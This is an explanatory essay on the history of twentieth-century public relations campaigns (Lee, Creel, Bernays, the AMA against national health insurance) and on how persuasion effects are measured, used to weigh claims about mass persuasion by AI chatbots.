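# What twentieth-century public relations suggests about persuasion by AI

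## What were public relations firms selling, and how is persuasion measured?

Public relations (PR) is paid work to shape what the public, the press or officials think of a client, often without revealing the client's involvement. It became a trade in the United States in the first three decades of the twentieth century, when railroads, coal companies and eventually the federal government hired former journalists to make their case. By the late 1920s, some practitioners openly claimed they could steer mass opinion. Many people now worry that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could actually do so by arguing with millions of people separately at almost no cost. PR practitioners left extensive records, and later researchers measured similar campaigns with some care, so the history of PR is a reasonable place to look for what limits mass persuasion.

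### From press agents to public relations counsel

Public relations firms' early clients wanted to improve their bad press. Around 1900, reform-minded journalists known as "muckrakers" were attacking big business, and the railroads in particular responded by hiring publicists to feed friendly stories to newspapers and magazines. Much of this publicity was clumsy, and Gehl and Lawson write in *Masters of Crowds* that it led to a further backlash against the railroads.

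Ivy Lee, who had covered business for New York newspapers, opened one of the country's first publicity firms with an older press agent, George Parker, in 1904 or 1905 (accounts differ). During a coal strike in 1906, Lee drafted a "Declaration of Principles". It guaranteed accurate facts and left editors to decide whether they were news, according to Penn Libraries' guide to the archive, *Ivy Ledbetter Lee Papers*. In the wording that EBSCO reprints, Lee also promised to tell editors, if they asked, on whose behalf an article had been sent out. The Pennsylvania Railroad had been keeping reporters away from accident sites, but Lee took them there. He was betting that people who had all the facts would judge business less harshly.

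Lee's best-documented job began in 1914. That April, a gun battle between striking miners and the state militia at Ludlow, Colorado, ended with women and children dead in a pit under the strikers' tents, where they had hidden. The Rockefeller family owned about 40% of the state's largest coal company and took much of the blame. Hallahan (2002), in *Ivy Lee and the Rockefellers' Response to the 1913-1914 Colorado Coal Strike*, reconstructed Lee's response from the correspondence. Lee talked John D. Rockefeller Jr. out of buying newspaper advertisements and proposed leaflets for "leaders of public opinion". He sent out nineteen, to a mailing list that grew from 11,000 names to 19,000. Each leaflet cost about $350 in expenses, or roughly three cents a copy at the start. Lee had them mailed from Denver in the coal company's envelopes, so recipients would have taken them for the mine operators'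 own work.

Hallahan found no support for the old charge that Lee set out to deceive, but found a gap between Lee's declared principles and his practice. For example, Lee wanted to tell the press that neither the mine guards nor the militia had ruthlessly destroyed life, a claim Hallahan calls dubious.

In August and September the miners' union mailed out 15 bulletins that copied the title, paper and typography of Lee's leaflets but told the union's side. Hallahan found no concrete evidence that the bulletins worked, and it is also hard to say whether Lee's leaflets did. Lee's assistant sorted newspaper clippings, and for the first ten days of November 1914 counted 28 favourable editorials, 14 hostile ones and 5 neutral. We can't tell from these counts what editors would have printed without the leaflets, let alone what their readers came to think.

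During the First World War, public relations gained a much bigger client, the US government. President Woodrow Wilson created the Committee on Public Information in April 1917, under the journalist George Creel, and abolished it in August 1919. The National Archives' *Records of the Committee on Public Information* list among its functions releasing government news, sustaining morale and running a system of voluntary press censorship. In *How We Advertised America*, Creel (1920) denied that the committee had been an agency of censorship in any degree and called it "the world's greatest adventure in advertising". He avoided the word "propaganda" because he thought the Germans had given it a bad name.

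The committee's scale was new. Creel counted 75,000 volunteer speakers, the Four Minute Men, who gave 755,190 short speeches in 5,200 communities. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the committee had separate bureaus for laborers, women, farmers, immigrants and other groups. This was an early version of microtargeting, in which different groups receive different ready-made messages. The committee's News Division wrote articles that papers could print free of charge, and Broom (2014), in *Creel, George*, argues that these often displaced the papers' own reporting. Like Lee's clippings, Creel's totals measure output and don't show how many listeners changed their minds.

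Edward Bernays, a nephew of Sigmund Freud, worked for that committee and became the best-known theorist of public relations. His role there is unclear. Drilled, a media outlet that has profiled him, notes that very little documentation survives and that he spent decades describing his work as integral to the committee's success. After the war he ran a firm with his wife, Doris Fleischman, and published *Crystallizing Public Opinion* in 1923 and *Propaganda* in 1928. Because the word "propaganda" had acquired a bad reputation, he promoted "public relations" as the name for the business, according to a profile in The Conversation.

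### The theory behind the service

The intellectual background came largely from the journalist Walter Lippmann, who was worried by all this. His 1922 book *Public Opinion* started from the fact that most people never see the events they hold opinions about. They respond to the pictures of the world in their heads, which Lippmann called a "pseudo-environment", but their actions have consequences in the real one. In one of his examples, the English, French and German residents of an island went on living as friends for six weeks in 1914 because the mail boat had not yet brought word that their countries were at war. Whoever supplies the pictures therefore has a good deal of power.

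Bernays (1928), in *Propaganda*, accepted most of that description and made it a selling point. He wrote that universal literacy had given the ordinary person "rubber stamps" instead of a mind, inked with slogans and editorials and identical to everyone else's. The few people who understood these habits formed an "invisible government", which Bernays thought a complex society needed. He argued that people belong to many overlapping groups, so someone who picks up an opinion at the Rotary Club will tend to carry it to church and to the golf club. Propagandists, he concluded, should create events and win over the people whom groups already follow, rather than argue with each citizen in turn.

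Bernays later called this the "engineering of consent". According to Gehl and Lawson, he and Fleischman proposed using polls, surveys and interviews to learn how the "group mind" worked, and then using the mass media to win support for a leader's program, much as an engineer applies physics to building a bridge.

It seems clearly right that people get most of their opinions about distant events second-hand. It doesn't follow that a hired specialist can decide what those opinions will be. That claim needs different evidence, and Bernays had an obvious reason to make it because he sold this service. Lippmann was more careful on this point than his reputation suggests. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a review of the evidence by two economists, places him with the pessimists who saw citizens as largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders. But Lippmann also wrote that in reasonably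 secure times the symbols that move the public are "subject to check and comparison and argument", because so many of them compete.

### Why anyone compares this with AI

AI-scale persuasion means using language models to try to change very many people's minds at once, through written messages or conversations. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cites warnings from scholars, governments and industry leaders that it could be used to manipulate public opinion on a mass scale. Bernays made much the same prediction about the press and radio, but he recommended using them this way.

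The technology differs in ways that bear on the prediction. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can ask why someone disagrees and respond to that particular objection, which previously took a canvasser on the doorstep. It can also fit what it writes to one person's traits, views or replies (personalization), whereas Creel's committee could only address people by group, with one bureau for farmers and another for immigrants. Lee and Bernays concentrated on editors and group leaders partly because nobody could afford to talk to everyone, and that reason is getting weaker. In 2025 Chen and colleagues paid about five cents in computing costs for each chatbot conversation, while Lee's leaflets cost about three cents each in 1914 money.

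None of this makes anybody listen, though. Lee could put a leaflet in 19,000 letterboxes, but he couldn't make anyone read it. Someone with a very persuasive chatbot still has to find people willing to talk to it.

### Units of persuasion

Most of the later evidence is reported in percentage points. The effect is the difference in average agreement or support, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people who got a message and a comparison group who did not. If 52% of the first group and 49% of the second back a policy, the effect is 3 points. When studies use different scales, researchers often convert effects to standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 30, a 3-point shift is 0.1 SD.

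A small percentage-point effect can mean that the message was weak. It can also mean that few people saw it, or that most of them already agreed. The persuasion rate corrects for the last two. It is the share of people reached, and not already convinced, whom a message converts. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as

$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

where $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the persuader wants, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares of each group who received the message, and $y_0$ is the share who would have done it with no message at all.

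In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a campaign mails reminders to vote, and turnout rises by 1 percentage point. If only 10% of the treatment group received a reminder, and 80% of the population was going to vote anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. This means the campaign persuaded half of the people who received a reminder and would not otherwise have voted. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also apply the formula to partisan news. The measured effects on vote share were 0.4 points for the arrival of Fox News on American cable systems, 2.2 points for an independent television channel in Russia, and 11.2 points for free subscriptions to the *Washington Post*. After the adjustment for exposure, all three persuasion rates fall between 10% and 20%.

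This kind of measurement was already possible when Bernays was writing. The same review describes an experiment that Harold Gosnell published in 1926, which, unlike Lee's clipping counts, had a comparison group. Gosnell gave 3,000 voters a card reminding them to register and gave 2,700 others nothing. Of the voters who got the card, 42% registered, compared with 33% of those who didn't, which is a persuasion rate of 13.4%.

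The rate can be too low or too high. When nobody knows how many people read a mailing, as is often the case, DellaVigna and Gentzkow assume that every recipient did, which makes their figure a lower bound. Jun and Lee (2023), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the quantity people usually have in mind as the probability that someone who would not have acted without the message acts with it, and show that the standard formula often overstates this probability. A high rate among the people reached also does not imply a large effect on a whole country, because the message may have reached few of its people.

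### From one listener to a whole public

To get from an individual effect to a shift in public opinion, it helps to write out everything that has to happen on the way:

net shift = (share reached × share attending × effect on those attending × share of the effect that lasts) − (the same product for opponents)

Chen and colleagues use a shorter version from the political scientist John Zaller, in which a voter must receive a message before they can accept it. The longer version splits "receive" into reach and attention, and adds decay (the fading of an effect over time) and counter-messaging (messages from opponents or public bodies that argue the other side or correct a claim).

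A hypothetical campaign reaches 40% of the public. A quarter of those people pay attention, the message moves them by 10 points on average, and a fifth of that movement remains when it matters. Across the whole public, the effect is 0.4 × 0.25 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.2 points, or about one person in 500. An opposing campaign half as effective would reduce this to 0.1 points, and an equally effective one would cancel it.

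Because the terms multiply, a drop in one can easily cancel a gain in another. Suppose a chatbot three times as persuasive replaces the message and moves the people who talk to it by 30 points, but only one in twenty of the people it reaches will talk to it. The shift is then 0.4 × 0.05 × 30 × 0.2, or 0.12 points, which is smaller than the original message produced. The numbers are invented, but they show why evidence that a model argues well isn't enough to show how much it could change public opinion.

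The formula leaves out some of what PR firms cared about most. People who choose to pay attention are not a random sample, and may already agree. Someone who was persuaded may persuade friends, as Bernays expected. Lee's leaflets were for editors and other prominent people, and if a leaflet had changed a senator's mind, the average effect over the whole public would barely have changed. So the formula works best for campaigns aimed directly at ordinary people, and less well for lobbying or planting stories in the press.

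Researchers mostly study these factors in two ways. In a survey experiment, they pay participants and randomly assign them either to read a message or hold a conversation, or to see something irrelevant. Payment more or less guarantees reach and attention, so the experiment isolates the effect on someone who hears the message out. If the researchers survey participants again some weeks later, they can also measure how much of the effect has lasted. In a field experiment, they randomize who gets the message in ordinary life, where people can throw away the leaflet or look away from the screen, and where the other side is often campaigning too. The result therefore combines most of the factors in a single number.

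That number is closer to what a client wants to know, but it tends to be small and hard to measure precisely. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a trial of a retailer's online advertisements on more than a million and a half Yahoo users. Only 64% of the people assigned to see the advertisements were shown any. The group as a whole spent 3% more than the control group, but even with a sample that large, the researchers could not distinguish the difference from chance. When a field experiment finds little or no effect, it is often impossible to tell whether the message failed to convince people or they never noticed it.

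Nobody knows precisely how much of an effect measured in a survey survives in the field. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to guess the share for YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. The median guess was 14%, so an advertisement that moved paid participants by 10 points would move real viewers by 1.4. Because these advertisements play in full, most of the expected reduction is presumably due to inattention. The guesses ranged from 1% to 60%, which would put the effect on real viewers anywhere from 0.1 to 6 points.

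## Did the early public relations campaigns work?

Early PR campaigns often reached a large part of the country. It is much harder to tell whether they changed anyone's mind, because the people running them hardly ever checked. Later researchers have re-examined two of the best-known successes, the bond drives of the First World War and the 1929 "Torches of Freedom" march, and both appear to have had much less effect than their reputations suggest.

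### The Four Minute Men

In 1917 Donald Ryerson gave a four-minute speech in a Chicago cinema. He took the idea to George Creel two days after the government set up its wartime publicity agency, the Committee on Public Information, and Creel made it a national program. The committee's final report describes the procedure. Anyone who wanted to run a local branch needed written endorsements from three prominent citizens. The branch chairman picked the speakers. For each topic, Washington sent out a bulletin with the main points, lines of argument and a sample speech, and every speaker wrote his own version. This let the government keep control of the message while having local people deliver it.

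The speakers also had unusually good conditions. They spoke during the intermission, when the audience was already seated, and the cinemas gave them the exclusive right to do so. Nobody who opposed the war could reply afterwards. Most later campaigns had to compete for attention and deal with opponents, but the Four Minute Men largely avoided both problems, at least inside the cinema.

Their totals are partly estimates. Local branches had reported only 505,190 of the 755,190 speeches Creel counted, and his staff estimated the other 250,000. They also estimated part of the audience. Their total of 314 million listeners was about three times the country's population, so it counts many people several times. They then allowed for towns with missing reports and rounded up to a million speeches and 400 million listeners. The teaching website History Matters gives Creel's claim as more than 7.5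 million speeches, ten times the official count, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

The best evidence on whether this changed behaviour comes from war bonds. The Four Minute Men ran a campaign for each of the four Liberty Loans, alongside posters, film stars and Boy Scouts. Kang and Rockoff (2006), in *Capitalizing Patriotism*, reasoned that a patriotic investor would accept a lower return on a Liberty bond than on a comparable private one. The Armistice in November 1918 suddenly removed much of that motive, and Creel ordered an end to the committee's domestic work within 24 hours. If patriotism had been holding up the price of the bonds, the price should then have fallen and the yield risen.

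Yields hardly moved for a year. The largest effect in any of Kang and Rockoff's regressions was 0.23 percentage points, and most were smaller. They attribute the low wartime yields mainly to tax exemptions and to direct and indirect purchases by the Federal Reserve. They also extrapolated from a government survey of nearly 13,000 households and estimated that ordinary families bought only about 8% of the bonds. Banks, other institutions and the very rich bought the rest.

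Price is a demanding test, though, because it measures how much interest the marginal investor would give up for the war, and that investor was probably a bank or a rich man rather than an ordinary person. Gillian Brunet, Eric Hilt and Matthew Jaremski found that the drives influenced how households invested long after the government had repaid the bonds, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Liberty Bond Drivers Had Long-Lived Effects on Investor Behavior*. So the drives probably got many ordinary people to do something new, even though they contributed little to paying for the war.

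Some of that was coercion. When the Comptroller of the Currency learned that six men with a new bank charter had bought only $200 of Liberty bonds between them, the government revoked the charter.

### Bacon and the 4,500 doctors

Bernays's standard example of winning over the people whom others follow was a campaign for Beech-Nut, which sold bacon. *The Scientists Who Shape What and How We Eat*, from CHIBE, a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes it. Bernays asked a doctor whether a bigger breakfast would be healthier, and the doctor said yes, because the body loses energy overnight. The doctor then wrote to 5,000 physicians asking whether they agreed. About 4,500 answered, and Bernays said that all of them agreed. He sent the result to newspapers, which reported that thousands of physicians were urging Americans to eat heavy breakfasts and mentioned bacon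 and eggs in their stories.

The doctors had endorsed a large breakfast, and Bernays turned this into an endorsement of bacon. He had also worded the question to make it easy for them to say yes. Readers saw what looked like independent medical advice and had no reason to suspect that a bacon company was paying for it.

Drilled reports that six months after the bacon campaign, Beech-Nut's sales had boomed and the old-fashioned heavy breakfast was back, but it gives no sales figures and no comparison with other bacon companies. The sources also disagree on basic facts. Drilled puts the campaign in the 1940s, about two decades later than the usual date. SourceWatch's *Edward Bernays* says Bernays sent the survey's results to 5,000 physicians, while CHIBE says his doctor asked them the survey question. A 90% response rate with no dissent would be remarkable for any postal survey, and the figure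 comes from Bernays's own recollection in a video for the Museum of Public Relations.

It's quite plausible that the campaign worked, since it asked people to make only a small change to an inexpensive habit and no competing campaign was promoting toast. But there isn't enough evidence to estimate how well it worked.

### Torches of Freedom

Bernays's most famous campaign was a staged news event for the American Tobacco Company. American Heritage's *Public Relations Campaign* (2025) recounts his version. George W. Hill, who ran the company, wanted to remove the stigma against women smoking in public. Bernays consulted the psychoanalyst A. A. Brill, who told him that some women saw cigarettes as symbols of freedom. Bernays's secretary then telegraphed thirty debutantes, and the feminist Ruth Hale supported an appeal to "Fight another sex taboo" (quoted in Trinity College's *Fake News*). On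 Easter Sunday 1929, about ten women walked down Fifth Avenue smoking. In his 1965 memoir, Bernays wrote that they had "caused a national stir", with front-page stories and pictures.

Vanessa Murphree, a historian of public relations, checked this against the newspapers. In *Teaching the Article*, her notes for teachers, she explains that she examined more than 250 articles. Many came from the scrapbooks Bernays left to the Library of Congress. The scrapbooks mostly contained the same few wire stories reprinted in different papers, and they are incomplete, as Bernays noted, because clipping services overlooked many articles. Murphree also searched three digital newspaper archives and found 35 stories.

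*Edward Bernays's 1929 "Torches of Freedom" march* (Murphree, 2015) concludes that Bernays staged the event carefully and won significant coverage, but that the press was much less impressed than he claimed. The *New York World* ran the headline "Paraders Ignore 10 Girl Smokers". Some papers gave the march a few lines among the day's brief items, and some reporters covering the Easter parade were more interested in hemlines. Several editors recognised the march as a publicity stunt, and one headline called the smokers "planted". But the *Evening Graphic* called the women the sensation of the parade, and a photograph of one smoking couple appeared in papers across the country.

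Murphree also looked at how the story grew. One biographer wrote that nearly every newspaper in America had covered the march, but in his notes he cites only three papers by name, along with Bernays's own files and recollections. Stanford's *Let's Smoke Girls*, part of a university collection of tobacco advertising, still presents the march as part of a clever and successful effort to turn cigarettes into symbols of women's independence.

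The trend in smoking gives some idea of whether the march led more women to smoke, which press coverage can't show. *Mixed Messages for Women* (Ernster, 1985) reports that women consumed 5% of American cigarettes in 1923 and 12% by 1929. These shares probably understate how many women smoked, because female smokers smoked fewer cigarettes than male smokers (2.4 a day against 7.2 in 1929). According to Sunday Magazine's *Sorority of Smoke on Wheels*, about 6% of women smoked in 1924 and 16% in 1929. The 1929 figures may include some months after the march, so it could have had a small effect. But the march came in the last year of a six-year rise, so it can't have caused most of it.

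Reports from the time fit this. In 1922, according to American Heritage's *1922 Seventy Five Years Ago*, newspapers announced that smoking was common among women students at Northwestern, the University of Chicago and Columbia's Teachers College, although other colleges reported little or none. By 1919 most restaurants had allowed women to smoke. Women who smoked still faced a real taboo, however. Topić (2021), in *An Analysis of the Smoking Debate ahead of Bernays' 'Torches of Freedom'*, read 294 *New York Times* articles from 1870 to 1929 and found that hostility to women who smoked grew during the 1920s. In 1928 the Senate received a proposal to ban women from smoking in the District of Columbia.

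Topić argues that Bernays joined an existing argument about women's equality rather than manipulating women into a new habit. This seems right about the timing but a little generous to Bernays, who was working for a cigarette company. Tobacco companies had also begun aiming advertisements at women in 1927, so even a jump in smoking right after the march could have had more than one cause.

### Selling free enterprise

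Two much larger campaigns tried to change what Americans thought about business. The first came from the National Association of Manufacturers, an employers' group that had shrunk from 5,350 members in 1922 to under 1,500 by 1933. In *The National Association of Manufacturers and Public Relations during the New Deal*, Tedlow (1976) reconstructed the campaign from the association's papers. Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the growth of unions alarmed the association's president, Robert Lund. He decided that the public misunderstood industry because manufacturers had never told their story, and he wanted the kind of help Ivy Lee and Bernays had given large corporations.

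The association spent $36,500 on public relations in 1934 and $793,043 in 1937, when this was more than half of its income. In 1937 it also received over $3 million worth of free billboard space, newspaper space and radio time. One series of twelve newspaper advertisements, sent out during some of the worst industrial conflict of the century, had the motto "Prosperity dwells where harmony reigns". In one, a construction worker on a girder waves to a man in a chauffeured car, above the words "I knew him when he pushed a wheelbarrow". The association offered the series to 367 newspapers, and more than 200 printed at least part of it. It also sponsored a radio serial in which a factory owner accused of pocketing profits turns out to have sold his own property to meet the payroll.

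Unlike Lee or Creel, the association also paid for a proper opinion survey. Before the campaign, its pollsters questioned more than 6,000 employees of manufacturing firms to find out what they thought and which appeals might reach them. Tedlow describes no later survey to see whether opinions had changed.

Roosevelt won re-election overwhelmingly in 1936 and won again in 1940. This suggests the campaign was ineffective, but only weakly, since he might have won by more without it. Tedlow thinks any answer has to be tentative. He suspects that so much repetition changed some minds, but also that the association's extremism gave the New Deal's defenders a convenient opponent. He is unsure whom the harmony advertisements were for. The prospect that their children might one day own a steel company was unlikely to persuade strikers to go back to work. The audience may have been the middle class,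 or the businessmen who paid for the advertisements.

After the war the Advertising Council, an industry body that had produced publicity for the war effort, took up the same cause with a softer message and far greater reach. *The Selling of America* (Griffith, 1983) reports that in 1946 the Council's radio spots produced over 300 million "listener impressions" a week (one impression is one message heard by one person), and that 900 magazines with a combined circulation of 120 million carried its advertisements. These totals cover all of its campaigns, not just the economic ones. In 1948 the Council offered the public a free-enterprise booklet, *The Miracle of America*. The first requests were "discouraging", and corporations eventually ordered more than half of the copies sent out, to give to their own employees and stockholders.

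In *Marketing the American Way*, Petrulis says the 1946–50 campaign failed, which he finds surprising because many of the same people had successfully sold war bonds. He argues that advertisers had not yet learned to sell policy ideas and that Americans resisted their heavy-handed attempts. Some of the material was certainly heavy-handed. The manufacturers' association, which was still campaigning, published a comic book in which the patriots of 1776 rebelled against "government planners" in London.

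There are at least two other explanations. People in a bond drive have something specific to do by a certain date and earn interest for doing it, whereas a campaign for the economic system gives them nothing in particular to do. The campaign for the economic system may also have had few people left to convert. An internal analysis by the manufacturers' association concluded as early as 1940 that Americans favoured the system. Business leaders' real worry was particular policies, such as price controls, which people could easily want while still believing in free enterprise.

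The judgment that the campaign failed rests on almost as little measurement as the claims that it succeeded. When C. W. McKee and H. G. Moulton surveyed such programs for the Brookings Institution in 1951, they found some evidence that people had noticed and remembered the advertisements, but none on how the advertisements had affected them. A year later, the journalist William H. Whyte argued in *Is Anybody Listening?* that nobody was. Griffith calls Whyte's essay "breezily impressionistic". The campaign clearly produced no large, obvious change, but it could have moved opinion by a point or two without anyone noticing.

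### Why the records show so little

The Committee on Public Information counted its speeches and clippings and also put a price on them. A clipping bureau had supplied over 15,000 articles about the Four Minute Men, averaging about 60 lines each. Staff calculated that the same space would have cost $225,000 as advertising, then raised this to $750,000 to allow for small-town papers. They added $4 for each of the million speeches, $2 in imaginary rent for each use of a theatre, and the volunteers' own office and travel expenses. The total was $9.4 million, which they presented as a return of nearly 95 times the government's outlay. This total did not measure whether listeners agreed with the speeches, and part of the "return" was money that the volunteers had spent.

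The people who supplied such figures had good reasons to make them large. The manufacturers' PR staff, for example, had to justify a budget that had grown more than twentyfold in three years. They could do so without lying, by taking some credit for any trend that suited them. When opinion seemed to turn to the right in 1938, Lund thought the association's work had contributed. When the Republican Wendell Willkie lost the 1940 election, the association pointed out that he had won more votes than any Republican before him, on a platform it had been promoting for seven years.

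Historians disagree about how well PR worked before the Depression, and Tedlow describes two opposing views. Alan Raucher thought practitioners' power to persuade had been greatly overestimated, and dismissed Bernays's account of his methods as "jabberwocky". Thomas Cochran thought PR was partly responsible for the public's warmer feelings towards business in the 1920s. But business was also prospering then, which could explain those feelings too, and without a comparison group it is hard to see how either historian could prove his case.

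Gosnell had already used a comparison group in his 1926 experiment on voter registration. Bernays (1928), in *Manipulating Public Opinion*, called the experimental psychologist's method "not as effective" in this field. A PR man had little to gain from testing his campaigns this way, since a good result would only confirm what he already told clients and a bad one could lose him their business.

PR's one well-documented success at changing minds was among businessmen. About 3,000 firms supported the manufacturers' campaigns in the mid-1930s, and almost four times as many did a decade later. The economist Robert Heilbroner suggested in 1957 that businessmen had come to believe the message they had meant for the public.

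### Helping along a change already under way

PR may have worked best when people were already moving in the client's direction, which would fit most of these cases. Brandt (1996) takes roughly this view of cigarettes in *Recruiting Women Smokers*. He attributes the growth of women's smoking between 1900 and 1940 to a range of social forces, including women's changing roles and a rising consumer culture, which advertisers and PR men recognised and used. They gave the cigarette meanings that made it appealing to women who were already dropping older rules. Griffith cites a 1977 study that reached a similar conclusion about public service advertising, finding that it mainly channels and reinforces what viewers are already inclined to do.

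Bernays said much the same when he was more careful. In 1928 he wrote that nobody could persuade a whole generation of women to wear long skirts, but that leaders of fashion might persuade them to wear evening dresses long at the back.

This view is hard to test. To know that a campaign sped up a trend, we would have to know how fast the trend would have moved anyway, and a PR man who merely attached himself to a trend would have left the same press clippings as one who accelerated it. The cases are also few, and they differ in other ways. The bacon campaign and the march faced no organised opponent with a budget, while the manufacturers faced the unions and a popular president.

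The distinction may not have mattered much to a client. If women were going to take up smoking with or without Bernays, American Tobacco only needed more of them to choose Lucky Strikes.

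## Why did the 1949 campaign against national health insurance succeed?

In 1949 the American Medical Association (AMA), whose members included about two-thirds of American doctors, began a campaign to stop President Truman's plan for national health insurance. The plan never reached a vote in Congress, and by 1954 enrollment in private medical insurance had roughly tripled. Unlike the bacon breakfast or the Easter march, this campaign left invoices and distribution records detailed enough for economists to estimate its effects. Alsan and Neberai (2024), in *Why Doesn’t the United States Have National Health Insurance?*, concluded that it both sold private insurance and turned people against Truman's plan. Their evidence for the effect on insurance sales is considerably better than their evidence for the effect on public opinion.

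### Campaigns, Inc.

The AMA hired Clem Whitaker and Leone Baxter, a husband and wife who had founded Campaigns, Inc. in California in 1933. It was the country's first PR firm to specialize in politics. California decides many questions by popular vote, so people who could sway voters had steady work there.

The firm made its name in 1934 by helping to defeat Upton Sinclair, a novelist and longtime socialist who had won the Democratic nomination for governor by promising to end poverty in the state. Whitaker and Baxter searched his books for damaging passages, including lines spoken by fictional characters, and newspapers printed them day after day. Sinclair lost by about 260,000 votes. Nobody can say how much the firm contributed, because Hollywood studios also put out staged newsreels against him, President Roosevelt declined to endorse him, and a third candidate took some 300,000 votes.

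Unlike Bernays, who tried to reach the public through its leaders, Whitaker and Baxter tried to reach politicians through the public, which economists call indirect lobbying. Baxter explained in 1951 that if you convince "the folks back home", you don't need to buttonhole the senator, because he will hear from them. *Interest Groups, Ideology, and Indirect Lobbying* (Alsan, Neberai and Ye, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, quotes the pair as saying that the average American "doesn't want to be educated" and that only a fight or a show would hold his interest.

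They had already fought a similar plan in California. In 1945 the governor, Earl Warren, proposed health insurance for the state's workers, paid for by a payroll tax. The state's doctors hired Campaigns, Inc., and the assembly rejected the bill by 39 votes to 38. The firm then publicized its work against Warren in a magazine it mailed to medical societies around the country, including the AMA's headquarters.

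### How the campaign worked

Truman unexpectedly won the election of November 1948, and his party regained control of Congress. He wanted a tax-financed plan to cover hospital, medical and dental care for everyone. Hospitals would have stayed private, and public funds would have paid the doctors. The AMA's president-elect spoke of "Armageddon", and the association charged its members a special levy to raise $3.5 million.

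Whitaker thought the plan would be easy to beat even though it was popular. Oscar Ewing, the official in charge of the plan, recalled Whitaker explaining that the first step was to give it a bad name, "socialized medicine". Ewing was an opponent recalling this two decades later, but the firm's written strategy also survives. Its short-term aim was to defeat the bill, and its long-term aim was to end "agitation" for public insurance by enrolling Americans in private plans.

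The campaign relied heavily on doctors to reach patients. The firm sent them about 50 million printed items, or roughly 300 for every doctor in the country, most of them for patients. Whitaker also wanted doctors to raise the subject themselves by encouraging patients who needed help with their bills to join a private plan. Alsan and colleagues note that most of the material contained little or nothing about whom a policy covered or what it cost. The most popular pamphlet, *The Voluntary Way is the American Way*, included a quotation attributed to Lenin that called socialized medicine the keystone of the socialist state. The Library of Congress could not trace the quotation.

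Doctors also approached local clubs and veterans' posts with resolutions that the firm had drafted. The clubs would pass them and send them to Congress, where they would look like spontaneous opposition. Some clubs barely read them, and one Kiwanis chapter sent in a resolution that still contained the firm's advice to "tailor this form resolution" to its own organization. Language models could now write a different resolution for every club.

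The newspaper advertising came late, in October 1950, just before the midterm elections. A full-page advertisement in about 9,000 newspapers showed a bald eagle above the question "Who runs America?" and described national insurance as an "un-American excursion into state socialism". The AMA had also asked some 23,000 corporations and 7,000 retailers to buy supporting advertisements. About 60% of the papers that ran the eagle advertisement also ran some of these, with an average of three per issue. The buyers included drugstores and an Oklahoma bank.

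The usual estimate is that these allies spent $19 million, far more than the AMA did. It comes from a hostile article in *The New Republic* dated 2 October 1950. Most of the advertisements had not run by then, so the figure was presumably a forecast.

The eagle advertisement ended by telling readers to ask their doctor about health insurance. State and local medical societies ran many of the plans under the name Blue Shield, so doctors were recommending their own profession's product. The advertisement also gave the public something specific to do, which the manufacturers' campaign for free enterprise never did.

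### Measuring the effect

Alsan and Neberai worked out how heavily the campaign had fallen on each part of the country. They took the number of pamphlets sent to each state from the firm's archive in Sacramento, and the circulation of each newspaper that ran the advertisement from the advertising agency's invoices. For each place they then calculated

$$\text{exposure} = \frac{\text{pamphlets}}{\text{people}} \times \text{AMA share of doctors} + \frac{\text{ad circulation}}{\text{people}} \times \text{share of likely readers}$$

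The likely readers are adults with more than five years of schooling. The circulation figure includes the allies' advertisements. The two halves are rescaled to count equally.

Alsan and Neberai then compared changes over time. If the campaign worked, private enrollment should have grown faster after 1948 in high-exposure states than in low-exposure ones, and support for Truman's plan should have fallen further. Comparing changes removes the effect of fixed differences between states, such as a tradition of self-reliance, and of anything that affected all states alike in a given year. They also controlled for income and union membership. The comparison is valid only if enrollment and support would have followed parallel trends in high- and low-exposure states without the campaign.

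Before the campaign, 3.4% of the population had the kind of private medical insurance they counted. In their preferred estimate, from the July 2025 revision, one additional standard deviation (SD) of exposure raised enrollment by 2 percentage points. They describe this as about 20% of the increase in enrollment over the period, but they got that figure by dividing 2.6 points, an estimate from a regression without the controls, by a total increase of 12.8 points. The preferred estimate gives about 16%. Both percentages describe the difference between states one SD apart in exposure, not the share of all the growth that the campaign caused.

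The evidence on opinion comes from Gallup polls, in which 68% of respondents with a view had approved of the administration's plans in 1945 and 1946. An additional standard deviation of exposure to the campaign lowered approval by 5 to 7 points, depending on the controls. The drop seems to have been larger among men, city-dwellers and Republican voters. Exposure did not affect whether people had heard of the plan, so the campaign seems to have changed opinions of the plan rather than awareness of it.

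These numbers changed slightly between versions. In May 2024, Alsan and colleagues reported a 5-point fall in approval, which they called about a quarter of the total decline. That November, Alsan and Neberai reported a 6-point fall and 14 million new enrollees. The 2025 revision still gives 6 points as its summary figure but reports 13 million enrollees, 4.4 million with medical insurance and 8.5 million with hospital insurance. Some people had both, so the total probably counts them twice. The figure of about 20% has not changed.

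### What else was changing?

Employers and unions are the usual explanation for the growth of private insurance. Wage controls during the war pushed employers to offer benefits instead of pay. In 1949 the Supreme Court let stand a ruling that unions could bargain over benefits, and in 1954 a change in the tax code exempted employers' payments for insurance. The wage controls came too early to explain a difference that appeared after 1948, and the data end in the year the tax law changed. The effect of the 1949 ruling is harder to separate from that of the campaign because both came in the same year. Controlling for union membership should account for some of the ruling's effect, but perhaps not all, since membership may have mattered more after the ruling.

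The enrollment result passes most of the other checks. High- and low-exposure states had followed similar trends before 1949. Pamphlets began to have an effect at about the time the campaign started, and advertisements began to have one in about 1950, when they first ran. Adding controls for war bond purchases, New Deal spending or the number of specialist doctors changed the estimate only slightly. A stricter test allowed for the possibility that the states drifted apart for other reasons after the campaign, by as much as they ever had before it. Under that test, the effect in 1951 could have been anywhere from 0.1 to 3.2 points, a wide range but above zero.

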